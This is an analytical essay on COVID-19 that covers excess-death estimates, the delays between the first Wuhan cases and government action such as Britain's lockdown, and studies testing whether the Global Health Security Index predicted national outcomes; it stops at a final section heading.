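Chen, Ye and colleagues avoided the missing-data problem in *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (January 2026) by studying only countries with reliable registers. The study covers 34 countries, nearly all of them rich, and some 352 million deaths. For each country, sex and age group, they fitted a trend and a seasonal cycle to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, projected both to the end of 2024, and compared the projection with actual deaths.

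Even among countries with good records, the toll varied widely. Between 2020 and 2022, New Zealand had 21 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while Germany had 212 more, the United States 405 more and Bulgaria 1,070 more. Germany's rates for the first two years imply about 82,000 excess deaths, a third below even the WHO's corrected figure. Most of this gap presumably comes from the baseline again, but a small part may arise because Chen and colleagues dropped the 53rd week of 2020, which fell during a winter wave.

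The study mainly tested whether COVID-19 mostly killed people who would soon have died anyway. If so, deaths should have dropped below the expected level once the pandemic eased. Chen and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in only three countries. It offset 10% of the earlier excess in Greece and 21% in Latvia and Poland. Most of the European countries were still above their old trend in 2024.

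This is good evidence against the strong version of the idea, that nearly all the victims had only months to live, but weaker evidence against milder versions. If a victim would otherwise have died in 2027, figures that end in 2024 don't include the resulting reduction in deaths. Continuing deaths from COVID-19 can also hide a fall in deaths from other causes. Among people aged 85 and over, the researchers found a significant drop in 10 of the 13 countries where they could calculate one.

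The three positive results are also less secure than they look. Mortality in Greece, Latvia and Poland was rising before the pandemic, so their baselines kept rising until 2024, and a rising baseline is easier to fall below than a falling one. Conversely, a European country may look unhealthy in 2024 because its mortality fell unusually fast from 2015 to 2019, at a pace that would not have lasted another five years.

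### Against the thresholds

None of these disputes is large enough to affect whether COVID-19 passed ten million deaths. The lowest figure in the three global ranges is 13.2 million, which covers only two years. Estimates for China's wave differ by 1.2 million deaths, about 5% of the WHO's total. The choice between excess and reported deaths does matter, and excess deaths are clearly the better measure for this purpose. The reported count leaves out people who died of COVID-19 without a test, and any sensible definition of a catastrophe would include them.

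A stricter reader might exclude deaths from disrupted health care. The toll would then fall below ten million only if the virus itself caused less than half of the excess deaths. That is possible, since nobody has reliably split the global total, but it would mean that disruption killed more people than the disease did.

The WHO's estimate of the death toll is roughly 0.3% of the world's population, or one person in 350. The higher threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 35 times that.

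### What a count of deaths leaves out

Death totals count a death at 30 the same as a death at 90, while counts of years of life lost give more weight to deaths at younger ages. Gavi's *Global health progress has stagnated, putting countless lives at risk, WHO warns* gives a figure of 336.8 million years lost in 2020 and 2021. That is almost 23 years for each excess death, which is surprisingly high given that most of the dead were over 65. Such calculations usually assume that everyone who died would otherwise have lived as long as people in a very healthy population, so the true loss was probably smaller. WHO finds that global life expectancy, another measure, fell from 73 years in 2019 to 71 in 2021, a level last seen in 2011, and was back to 73 by 2022.

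Neither measure includes harms other than death, such as a child's missed year of school, a family's lost income or a surviving patient's lasting lung damage. This creates a bias when researchers compare policies, because a long school closure that saved a few lives shows up only as a gain. It also affects which events count as global catastrophes. Bostrom and Cirkovic include economic damage, so a future pandemic that killed few people but halted the world economy for a year could still qualify.

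### Counting fast enough to matter

The WHO published its death toll for 2020 to 2023 three years after it ended the emergency. By the end of 2025, only 18% of its member states had sent it their mortality data for 2024, and 32% had never sent any data on causes of death. A government deciding whether to close schools next week needs to know how many people are dying now, but in much of the world that figure isn't available.

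The choice of baseline would matter less in a much worse catastrophe, because deaths would far exceed any reasonable baseline, as they did in Peru, where they nearly doubled in 2020 and 2021. Counting deaths accurately would be more important but also harder, because the clerks and doctors who register them would be among the sick and the dead. Countries with good registers today might then have to rely on improvised evidence, as researchers did for China.

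Researchers could test household surveys, reports from local informants, obituary counts and search data in places with complete death registers, to see which come closest to the true number of deaths and how quickly. The research question is which of these methods can estimate deaths to within, say, a quarter of the true figure in a few weeks, in a country that does not register most deaths, and what it would cost to have them running before the next emergency.

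## Why did the warnings of early 2020 not bring earlier action?

The WHO alerted every government to an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 5 January 2020, but most governments did little about it until March. Five things have to happen before a warning can save lives. Doctors or laboratories have to detect the disease, officials have to report it, an international body has to declare that it threatens other countries, and governments elsewhere have to believe the warning and act on it.

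Most of the dates below come from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that the WHO's member states requested in May 2020. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, co-chaired the Panel. It interviewed officials in China and elsewhere and examined the WHO's internal documents.

### Detecting the disease and reporting it

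Later tests showed that at least 41 people admitted to hospital in Wuhan between 16 December 2019 and 2 January 2020 had COVID-19. On 24 December doctors sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to treatment. Sequencing of such samples found signs of a new coronavirus similar to the one that caused SARS, which had killed 774 people in 2003. On 27 December a hospital reported several cases to a district disease-control centre, according to a Chinese government white paper cited in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*. Detection therefore came about 11 days after the first of these admissions, which seems quick for a new disease in midwinter, when pneumonia is common.

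News of the outbreak also spread quickly. On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices, and by the next morning a Chinese business publication had reported on one of them. The WHO learned of the outbreak from three sources on 31 December: an email from Taiwan's disease-control agency, an alert on the outbreak-reporting site ProMED, and a public bulletin in Wuhan noticed by the WHO's China office. The WHO asked China for more information on 1 January, received details of 44 cases on 3 January and alerted all governments on 5 January.

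Two other important pieces of information took longer to become public. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, but no complete sequence was public until 11 January. By then, a Shanghai laboratory's sequence had been in a database, unpublished, for six days. Official confirmation that the virus spread between people came only on 20 January, when Chinese experts announced it on national television and added that health workers had caught it.

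There were signs in December that the virus was spreading between people. One woman who fell ill had visited the Huanan Seafood Market, the suspected source. Her husband and son had not, but their chest scans showed similar patterns. Later studies could link only 55% to 66% of the early confirmed cases to the market. The Panel judges that by the end of December there were signs that spread between people was likely, though not certain. Even so, on 14 January the WHO passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence for it. The WHO's regional office reported limited spread on 19 January, and on 21 January the WHO called it "now very clear", as Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021) recounts. People left Wuhan freely until the city locked down on 23 January.

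*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a plan for a study of reporting delays, attributes timely reporting to a state's capacity to find an outbreak and its willingness to tell others. Wuhan's doctors and laboratories had the capacity. Some of the delay until 20 January was probably due to real scientific doubt, and some was due to reluctance, because a government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and travel.

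The Panel's main report gives 830 cases and 25 deaths at the time of the Wuhan lockdown, while its companion report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), gives 581 cases and 17 deaths. The two reports also date Japan's first case one day apart. Neither discrepancy changes the length of any link.

### An alarm with two settings

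Under the International Health Regulations (IHR) as they stood in 2020, the WHO relied on states to report their own outbreaks. Local officials had to pass an urgent event up to the national government, which had 48 hours to assess it. If it might be an international emergency, the government then had 24 hours to notify the WHO. An event qualified if it met at least two of four conditions:

- a serious effect on public health
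- an unusual or unexpected character
- a significant risk of spreading to other countries
- a significant risk that other countries would restrict travel or trade

The WHO could treat a news report or an email from Taiwan as a tip, but then had to ask the affected state to verify it. The rules also required the WHO to keep much unconfirmed information confidential, and it could not send experts without the state's permission. Chinese authorities agreed on 15 January to a visit to Wuhan, and the first WHO team arrived on 20 January.

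The Director-General's strongest formal power was to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), after consulting a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to recommend a declaration. It had only two choices, emergency or no emergency, and it asked the WHO to consider creating an intermediate level. The Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. The committee met again a week later and recommended the declaration. The Director-General made it on 30 January, when other countries had reported 98 cases.

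The declaration did not oblige governments to act. The committee said it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts, but it did not recommend any travel restrictions. In the Panel's view, the rules emphasized what governments should not do, such as needlessly blocking trade, more than what they should do.

During February many people urged the WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that the IHR did not use. The WHO did so on 11 March, partly because it was alarmed at how little governments were doing, and many governments then took serious action. The word may have had little to do with this, because by then 118,000 cases had been reported and some hospitals were filling up. The timing therefore doesn't show that the unofficial word worked better than the official alarm.

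### Ninety-eight days

The table follows the warning from the first known hospital admissions in Wuhan to Britain's lockdown. The last two rows draw on the British inquiry discussed below.

| Link | Starts | Ends | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | First known admissions, 16 December | Hospital reports a cluster, 27 December | 11 |
| Reporting | 27 December | China confirms spread between people, 20 January | 24 |
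| Declaring | 20 January | PHEIC, 30 January | 10 |
| Believing (Britain) | 30 January | Advisers realise how far the virus has spread, 13 March | 43 |
| Acting (Britain) | 13 March | Lockdown, 23 March | 10 |

The boundaries between these stages are partly a matter of judgement. If belief began on 2 March, when the Prime Minister first chaired the government's crisis committee, then the government took 32 days to believe the warning and another 21 to act on it. Either way, more than half of the 98 days came after the WHO had issued its highest alert.

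However, counting days understates the harm from the reporting delay. In early January nearly all known cases were in one city, so acting a day sooner there might have prevented outbreaks in many countries, while acting a day sooner in Britain in March could have helped only Britain and the places its travellers visited.

### Should officials have assumed the worst?

The Panel thinks the WHO should have followed the precautionary principle and presumed from the start that the virus spread between people. The WHO warned that such spread was possible and advised health workers to protect themselves, but the Panel thinks it could also have told governments to take precautions on that assumption. A later journal article, summarised in the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, makes the same criticism about spread by people without symptoms, while acknowledging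 the benefit of hindsight.

Early precautions can be worthwhile even when a virus is unlikely to spread between people, because the loss they avert can be far larger than their cost. Suppose precautions cost C whether or not the virus spreads, and avert a loss of L if it does. If the probability of spread is *p*, precautions are worthwhile on average when *p* × L is greater than C. If L is a hundred times C, any chance of spread above 1% is enough. In early January 2020 the chance was clearly much higher than 1%.

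Sceptics reply that false alarms waste money and erode trust. In 2009 the WHO declared an influenza pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used only a small fraction, and a committee of European parliamentarians accused the WHO of causing unjustified fear. A false alarm may also make people less likely to heed the next warning, and C omits this harm if it includes only the price of the precautions. Some evidence of this effect comes from the British inquiry, which found that Prime Minister Boris Johnson was slow to see the danger in 2020 partly because earlier outbreaks had made him sceptical.

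Presuming that a new respiratory germ spreads between people would sometimes be wrong. H7N9 influenza, which appeared in China in 2013, infected more than 1,500 people, mostly through contact with poultry, and never spread easily between people. But new respiratory germs turn up only every few years, so the rule would not cause constant false alarms. The cost of a false alarm also depends on which precautions it triggers. Giving nurses masks and isolating patients costs little, and the presumption would easily have justified both by 5 January. Closing borders costs far more and needs stronger evidence. The sceptics' reply therefore seems a better argument for an alarm with several levels than for waiting until spread is certain.

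### Britain's lost month

Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*, Hallett (2025) examined how the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their main decisions. "February 2020 was a lost month," she said when she published it on 20 November. The Independent Panel had used the phrase "lost month" about the whole world in 2021.

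British officials had several clear warnings by early February. On 28 January SAGE, the scientific committee that advises the government in emergencies, noted "limited evidence" that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The Herald reports that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the health secretary, Matt Hancock, the same day that there was credible evidence of this from Germany. All four UK governments knew that, in a reasonable worst case, the virus would infect up to 80% of the population.

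The UK's four governments did not at first treat the virus as an emergency. Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of the crisis committee, COBR, until 2 March, and neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the mid-February school holiday (Ben Ireland, *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes*, 2025). The Welsh Cabinet did not discuss the virus before 25 February, and ministers in Northern Ireland and Scotland were still discussing it under "any other business" on 24 and 25 February, according to Hallett's executive summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

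On 3 March the British government published a plan to contain the virus first and then delay its spread, but Hallett finds that containment had already failed. Britain had recorded only 39 cases by then, largely because it could test so few people. On 13 March SAGE concluded that there were several times more cases than it had thought and that hospitals would run out of room. The government advised people to keep their distance from 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March, when cases were doubling every three to four days, or growing three- to fivefold a week. According to modelling that Hallett accepts, the final week's delay led to about 23,000 deaths in England.

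The executive summary appears to be wrong in saying that thousands of cases had been identified outside China by the end of January, because the Panel's figure for 30 January is 98. The criticism of February doesn't depend on the larger number, but that number, if correct, would make it easier to accept Hallett's claim that the danger should have been clear by the end of January.

### Governments that acted in January

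Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day its officials emailed the WHO. It opened a central command post on 20 January, a day before it confirmed its first case, and soon barred visitors from Wuhan and banned the export of masks. Taiwan is not a WHO member (Su and Han, 2020, *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*) and had no inside source at the organisation. It reported seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020.

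Taiwan could control entry more easily because it is an island, but some countries with long land borders also moved early. Thailand activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January, nine days before it confirmed its first case. Viet Nam, which borders China, ordered an urgent action plan on 16 January. Singapore set up a task force of several ministries on 22 January. The Panel notes that such early responders were a small minority and that most had experience of SARS or MERS, another coronavirus disease.

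The date of a lockdown alone is a poor guide to whether a government acted late. New Zealand entered lockdown on 25 March, two days after Britain, yet it contained its first wave. It had confirmed its first case on 28 February, four weeks after Britain. A fair comparison has to measure each country's delay from when the virus began to spread there, and in most countries nobody knows that date exactly.

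### Three explanations

Missing information explains much of the delay before 20 January. Until then, governments had no confirmation that the virus spread between people and could reasonably hope that closing one market had solved the problem. Missing information explains less of the delay in February, because Taiwan and Thailand had already acted on public reports that every other government could read.

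Some information was also missing because of earlier decisions. Outside China, laboratories at first tested mainly people with symptoms who had recently been in Wuhan. Most of the cases they found were therefore travellers from China, which made it look as though the virus was not spreading locally and gave officials little reason to test anyone else. Britain had too few tests to check more widely for local spread, but it could at least have treated its case count as almost meaningless.

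Hallett gives some support to the second explanation, wishful thinking. She attributes Johnson's slowness partly to his optimism that the outbreak would come to nothing, and finds that officials gave him misleading assurances about the country's preparedness. The Panel describes something similar in many countries, where governments unsure of the danger found waiting less burdensome than acting. But Johnson's temperament cannot explain why four British governments, led by politicians from five parties, all wasted the same month.

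Politicians were also partly following scientific advice. SAGE advised against restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak, partly because Whitty and the chief scientific adviser feared that people would tire of them. Hallett finds that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science. According to the BBC, Whitty also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, later said the experts "advised us to do almost nothing". Cummings had his own record to defend, but Hallett's account of SAGE's advice partly supports his claim.

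The third explanation is that governments had no plan tied to the signal. A PHEIC triggered no automatic action, so each government had to decide from scratch what to do. Britain had a pandemic plan, but it was for influenza and assumed that a country could slow the virus but not stop it, so doing little in February was close to what the plan intended. By contrast, several Asian governments had set up command structures after SARS, and they activated them in January.

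This last explanation fits the evidence best, though it is hard to separate from the second. SARS left Asian governments with plans, but it also left them afraid of new coronaviruses, and either could have made them act. Britain's second wave makes missing information look even less important. By autumn 2020 its governments had far better data, months of experience and explicit warnings, and the virus was clearly no longer a distant threat, yet they acted late again. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it did not impose a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October.

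### What newer surveillance can detect

People shed many viruses in their faeces, often before they feel ill, so one sewage sample can cover thousands of people, whether or not they see a doctor. By 2025 laboratories in many countries were testing sewage for SARS-CoV-2, influenza, polio and other known germs. That autumn German scientists found wild poliovirus in sewage from Hamburg, although no one there had a confirmed case. The virus's genes linked it to Afghanistan.

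Such tests find only the germs that laboratories look for, so they would have missed SARS-CoV-2 in December 2019. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can in principle reveal an unknown virus. Some programmes now apply it to city sewage or aircraft waste, but a new virus makes up a tiny share of the material in sewage, so it may have to infect many people before sequencing detects it. Sequencing samples from patients is more direct, and it identified the virus in Wuhan within days. Alert doctors may still notice a disease that puts people in hospital sooner than a sewage laboratory would, but sewage could provide the only early warning of a disease that spreads unnoticed for months before making anyone seriously ill.

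These methods would probably have helped more in February 2020 than in December 2019. A test for the virus existed by mid-January, and weekly sewage samples from London or Milan could have shown that it was spreading among people who had never been near Wuhan. Officials would then have had local evidence as well as foreign reports, though they might still have dismissed it as a laboratory error. Some stored samples suggest that the virus was outside China in late 2019, but the Panel notes that researchers had not ruled out contamination.

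### Agreeing in advance what to do

A government could decide before an outbreak what it will do when a particular warning arrives. For example, confirmation of a new respiratory virus in two countries might automatically release money for tests and require hospitals to isolate suspected patients. The Panel wants each step of an alert to trigger the next without delay, and the WHO to tell countries, on the day it declares a PHEIC, who should do what. Governments have since amended the IHR to add a higher level of alarm, but this will speed up responses only if countries attach actions to it.

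Triggers can also come too late. During the pandemic, some countries imposed lockdowns when infections passed a threshold or hospitals were nearly full, and the Panel found that these measures often lagged behind the epidemic. People enter hospital a week or more after catching the virus, so the epidemic has grown much larger by the time a trigger based on hospital beds is met. An earlier signal would cause more false alarms. Ministers can also ignore a trigger, or suspend it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

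Researchers could time the five links for SARS, the 2009 influenza pandemic, MERS, Ebola and later outbreaks, as well as COVID-19. The 7-1-7 public health target offers a standard for part of this work. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the first response. Researchers could also test triggers in exercises where every team of officials receives the same ambiguous reports, but only some teams have a rule for acting that was agreed in advance. They would record how long each team takes to act and how often it acts needlessly. The aim would be to learn which link usually causes the most delay, and whether triggers agreed in advance save enough time to justify the false alarms they cause.

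## Did preparedness before 2020 predict how countries fared?

Some Asian governments acted in January 2020 partly because they had plans and command structures ready. If such preparation saved lives, countries that scored higher on preparedness before the pandemic should have lost fewer people. The best-known measure, the Global Health Security Index, was published in October 2019 and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries. From 2020 to 2022 the United States had nearly twice Germany's rate of excess deaths, and by the end of 2023 more than 235,000 deaths in the UK had involved COVID-19, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

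### What the Index measured

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security built the Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works on nuclear and biological dangers. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported at the launch that the work took two and a half years and that 110 researchers collected the data. The researchers answered 140 questions about each country in six categories: prevention, early detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality, infrastructure and public confidence in government.

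The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored countries' preparedness on a scale from 0 to 100. The United States scored 83.5 and the UK 77.9, but the average was just over 40, and its main finding was that no country was fully prepared.

The researchers chose to use only public information, according to NTI's launch statement. Anyone can therefore check a score, but a published plan earned credit even if no official had ever tried to follow it.

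In April 2020, NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* pointed out weaknesses within the United States' overall score. The country ranked 175th on access to health care and scored zero for public confidence in government. NTI argued that capacity is not enough if a country doesn't make full use of it.

Averaging a country's scores can hide a severe weakness in one area. Suppose one country scores 90 out of 100 for its laboratories and 10 for its leaders' readiness to use them, while another scores 50 for both. Both average 50. But if results depend on the product of the two scores, the first country achieves 9% of what is possible and the second 25%.

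### Early tests pointed the wrong way

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the Index tracked deaths per million people in the first months of the pandemic. It also tested the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of a country's capacities under a WHO process. It used the correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two figures have no straight-line relation. The two sets of scores correlated closely with each other, at 0.82, but only weakly with deaths, at 0.31 and 0.37. Both correlations with deaths were positive, so countries that looked better prepared tended to have more deaths, the opposite of what the scores would be expected to show.

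The result depended heavily on the date of the comparison. For the major EU countries and the UK, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 early on, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that started earlier. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries also recorded their infections and deaths more completely. This made those countries look worse in official figures.

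### Two larger studies

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) examined 177 countries up to the end of September 2021 in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, using modelled figures that allow for unreported cases and deaths. They first estimated what each country's results would have been under average conditions, including season, altitude, population density and income for infections, and age, body weight, smoking and income for fatality. They then compared the adjusted results with 28 indicators, one at a time.

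Scores on the Index and the Joint External Evaluation had no meaningful link with infection or fatality rates, and neither did scores on any of their components. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but also low adjusted rates of both infection and fatality. Burundi's figures, like those of most African countries, depend heavily on modelling.

Countries with more trust did have fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9%. Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3%. Neither kind of trust was linked to fatality rates, which is plausible, because trust can affect whether people keep their distance but has less effect on what happens once they are in hospital.

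Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a different result for 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. If two countries of equal size each lost 20,000 people, but at American rates the older one would have lost 40,000 and the younger one 10,000, their ratios would be 0.5 and 2, meaning the younger country did four times worse.

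This adjustment changed the correlation between Index scores and excess death rates from 0.11 to −0.39. With income held constant, each extra five points on the Index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average was 1.79. Three of the eight researchers worked at NTI and a fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to launch the Index, so they had some stake in the result, though they also published the check that most undermines it.

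### Why the two studies disagree

Bollyky and colleagues corrected for age and unreported deaths, so a failure to do so cannot explain the *Lancet* result. They took their figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, the same modelling group that produced the estimate of 18.2 million deaths for 2020 and 2021.

One difference between the studies is the outcome they measure. If preparedness cut infections by 10% and the share of infected people who die by 10%, it would cut deaths by 19%. A study of deaths could detect that more easily than a study that looks for each smaller effect separately.

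How the studies adjusted for income also matters. Bollyky and colleagues first removed the effect of income from the outcomes, then compared what was left with the unadjusted scores. Richer countries have higher scores, so the first step also removes some of any real effect of preparedness. In a simple linear model, if income explains a share *R*² of the variation in scores, the second step recovers only 1 − *R*² of the true link, or half of it when *R*² is one half. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this by putting income and the Index into the same regression. Unlike the *Lancet* study, however, they did not use logarithms, so a few countries with terrible results (the highest ratio was 14.3) could shift their fitted line substantially. It is unclear how much each of these differences contributes.

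More seriously, the link depends on which death estimates one uses. It disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's figures with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. In countries that score below 40 on the Index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on reported deaths, which poor countries undercount. They may be right, but nobody can check without good death registers. The link may also be circular. If modellers predict a country's deaths partly from its general condition, and the Index also measures that condition, the estimates and the Index will correlate however many people actually died.

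Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided most of this by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant within either group.

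| Study | Countries | Outcome | Higher Index scores went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections, and fatality among the infected | No meaningful difference in either |
| Ledesma and colleagues, IHME figures | 183 | Excess deaths, adjusted for age and income | Fewer deaths |
| Ledesma and colleagues, WHO or *Economist* figures | Same analysis | Same outcome | No clear difference |
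| Jang and colleagues, all together | 59 | Excess deaths, 2020 and 2021 | Fewer deaths |
| Jang and colleagues, within income groups | 59 | Excess deaths by year | No clear difference in most years |

Splitting the sample leaves fewer countries and a narrower range of scores in each group, so the analysis could easily miss a modest real effect. Still, the pattern suggests that the Index mainly measured wealth and good government. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found a rank correlation of −0.69 between income per head and age-adjusted excess deaths in selected countries. In Ledesma and colleagues' analysis, the risk environment was the only category linked to deaths under all three sets of death estimates. With IHME's estimates, the adjusted death ratio had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness but only −0.12 with the indicator for exercising response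 plans, and the latter could be chance.

### Plans, exercises and stockpiles

The weak result for exercises is less surprising given the general bias towards influenza that Rietveld and colleagues describe, both in national exercises and in the WHO's own preparations. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, many European governments revised their plans, and some of the new plans advised against masks and border closures.

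This bias affected what governments thought was possible. Planners with only influenza in mind had little reason to build a large contact-tracing system, because influenza usually passes from one person to the next in about three days and tracers struggle to keep up. The original SARS-CoV-2 took closer to five days, which gave tracers a better chance, though spread by people without symptoms reduced that advantage.

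In 2019 the Netherlands held an exercise that simulated an influenza epidemic. It dealt mostly with communication and with coordination between health managers, and little with the painful choices a real epidemic requires. Participants later told a journalist that it had been nothing like COVID-19. One, who ran a group of regional hospitals, had found the exercise useful but said nobody had thought such an outbreak would ever happen.

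The UK had a clearer warning from its main exercise, Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in 2016. It found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", yet in 2019 the Index ranked the UK second in the world. Central government withheld the exercise's lessons from local councils, according to evidence reported by Dan Peters in *The MJ*, a magazine for local government.

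British officials had also rehearsed for a coronavirus, but the government based its early response in 2020 on influenza. Rietveld and colleagues report that the government had not carried out key recommendations from its exercises, including those on protective equipment and contact tracing. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts in England, lists the neglect of testing, tracing and isolation among the public inquiry's main findings.

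Stockpiles also shrank. The UK's pandemic influenza stockpile was worth about £831 million in 2013 and lost 40% of its value over six years, falling to roughly £500 million. In California, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration built up stores of ventilators and protective equipment, and the administration of his successor, Jerry Brown, sold or destroyed them. Governors have an incentive to cut such stockpiles because storage costs money every year and they will probably have left office before anyone needs the ventilators.

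### The UK Inquiry's first report

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, is the fullest examination of British preparations. The Inquiry obtained more than 200 witness statements and heard from 68 witnesses. Hallett concluded that the UK, despite its reputation as one of the best-prepared countries in the world, was "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, let alone Covid-19. The population had high levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, and health and care services had almost no spare capacity even in normal times.

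Hallett found four major flaws in the 2011 influenza strategy, the only UK-wide plan for a pandemic. The best known is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic", as *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic* (Ireland, 2024) reported. The plan also gave too little thought to prevention and to whether a response would be proportionate, and it lacked an effective economic and social strategy.

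The strategy assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of those might die. In the UK, with 67 million people, that would be 837,500 deaths. Planners aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. So when officials called the country well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale. The toll of 235,000 over almost four years was well within what they had prepared for.

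Hallett distinguishes two strategies for reducing the harm from an epidemic. Mitigation delays and flattens the peak, while accepting that a similar number of people will eventually catch the disease. Suppression cuts infections enough to make the epidemic shrink, which protects most people at least for a time. The 2011 strategy did not adequately address how to do either.

Hallett traces part of the trouble to how the government assessed risk. Officials relied on single worst-case scenarios and did not ask what the country could do about them. A country that can test and isolate people on a large scale faces a smaller risk from the same virus. If an assessment leaves out that capacity, ministers cannot use it to see how much building the capacity would reduce the risk.

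The Inquiry's evidence is much richer than any index, but it covers only one country and was gathered with hindsight. It shows that the plan was poor, but not how many lives a better one would have saved. Hallett says only that some of the human and financial cost "may have been avoided". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* sets out her ten recommendations. They include a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and an action plan within six. She also wants "red teams" of outsiders to challenge official plans, and an independent statutory body to assess preparedness.

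### What the scores left out

Countries with recent experience of a dangerous outbreak often did better at first than expected from their Index scores. Rietveld and colleagues give as examples Southeast Asian countries that had faced SARS and West African countries that had faced Ebola. Sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest average Index score of any region, 32.9, against 65.8 for high-income countries. But experience does not guarantee success at every stage. Taiwan and Viet Nam were good at preventing infections up to September 2021, but Bollyky and colleagues estimate that a high share of infected people died.

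Political willingness to act is harder to score. In a September 2020 report described by YubaNet (2020), Alexandra Phelan and Rebecca Katz of Georgetown University blamed the failure of preparedness on a failure of governance, including chronic underinvestment and weak cooperation. Willingness can also change quickly. In the United States, the Obama administration made pandemics a priority, but the Trump administration downgraded the post of pandemic adviser, so its holder could no longer convene the cabinet.

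Trust is usually thought to help because people follow health rules more readily if they trust the government and expect their neighbours to follow the rules. Surveys during the 2009 influenza pandemic and Ebola outbreaks support this. Bollyky and colleagues found that trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates in richer countries, but it was associated with fewer infections even in the first ten months of 2020, before mass vaccination. They then used smartphone data to test whether reduced travel was another explanation, and found it significantly linked to low corruption but not to trust. How trust reduced early infections, if it did, is therefore still unknown.

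The kind of trust also matters. Ledesma and colleagues found that, after adjusting for income, public confidence in government was associated with fewer deaths, but trust in the government's health advice was not.

Governments can win trust during a crisis. During Liberia's Ebola epidemic, communities celebrated survivors. Trained youth leaders, pastors and imams visited households every day to find the sick. In 2020, some leaders instead undermined trust, as when President Jair Bolsonaro urged Brazilians to ignore his own health ministry's distancing advice.

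Leaders also had to explain advice that kept changing. Rietveld and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by new scientific findings from uncertainty caused by public figures disputing the science. A government can prepare people for the first kind by saying early on that its advice will probably change. If it doesn't, each revision looks like an admission of error, and people may stop trusting the scientists.

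Rietveld and colleagues praise Germany's Angela Merkel and New Zealand's Jacinda Ardern for factual, cautious communication. Yet Germany had many excess deaths from 2020 to 2022, while New Zealand had slightly fewer deaths than expected. Good communication may have helped both countries, but it did not determine the outcome.

### What comparisons between countries can't show

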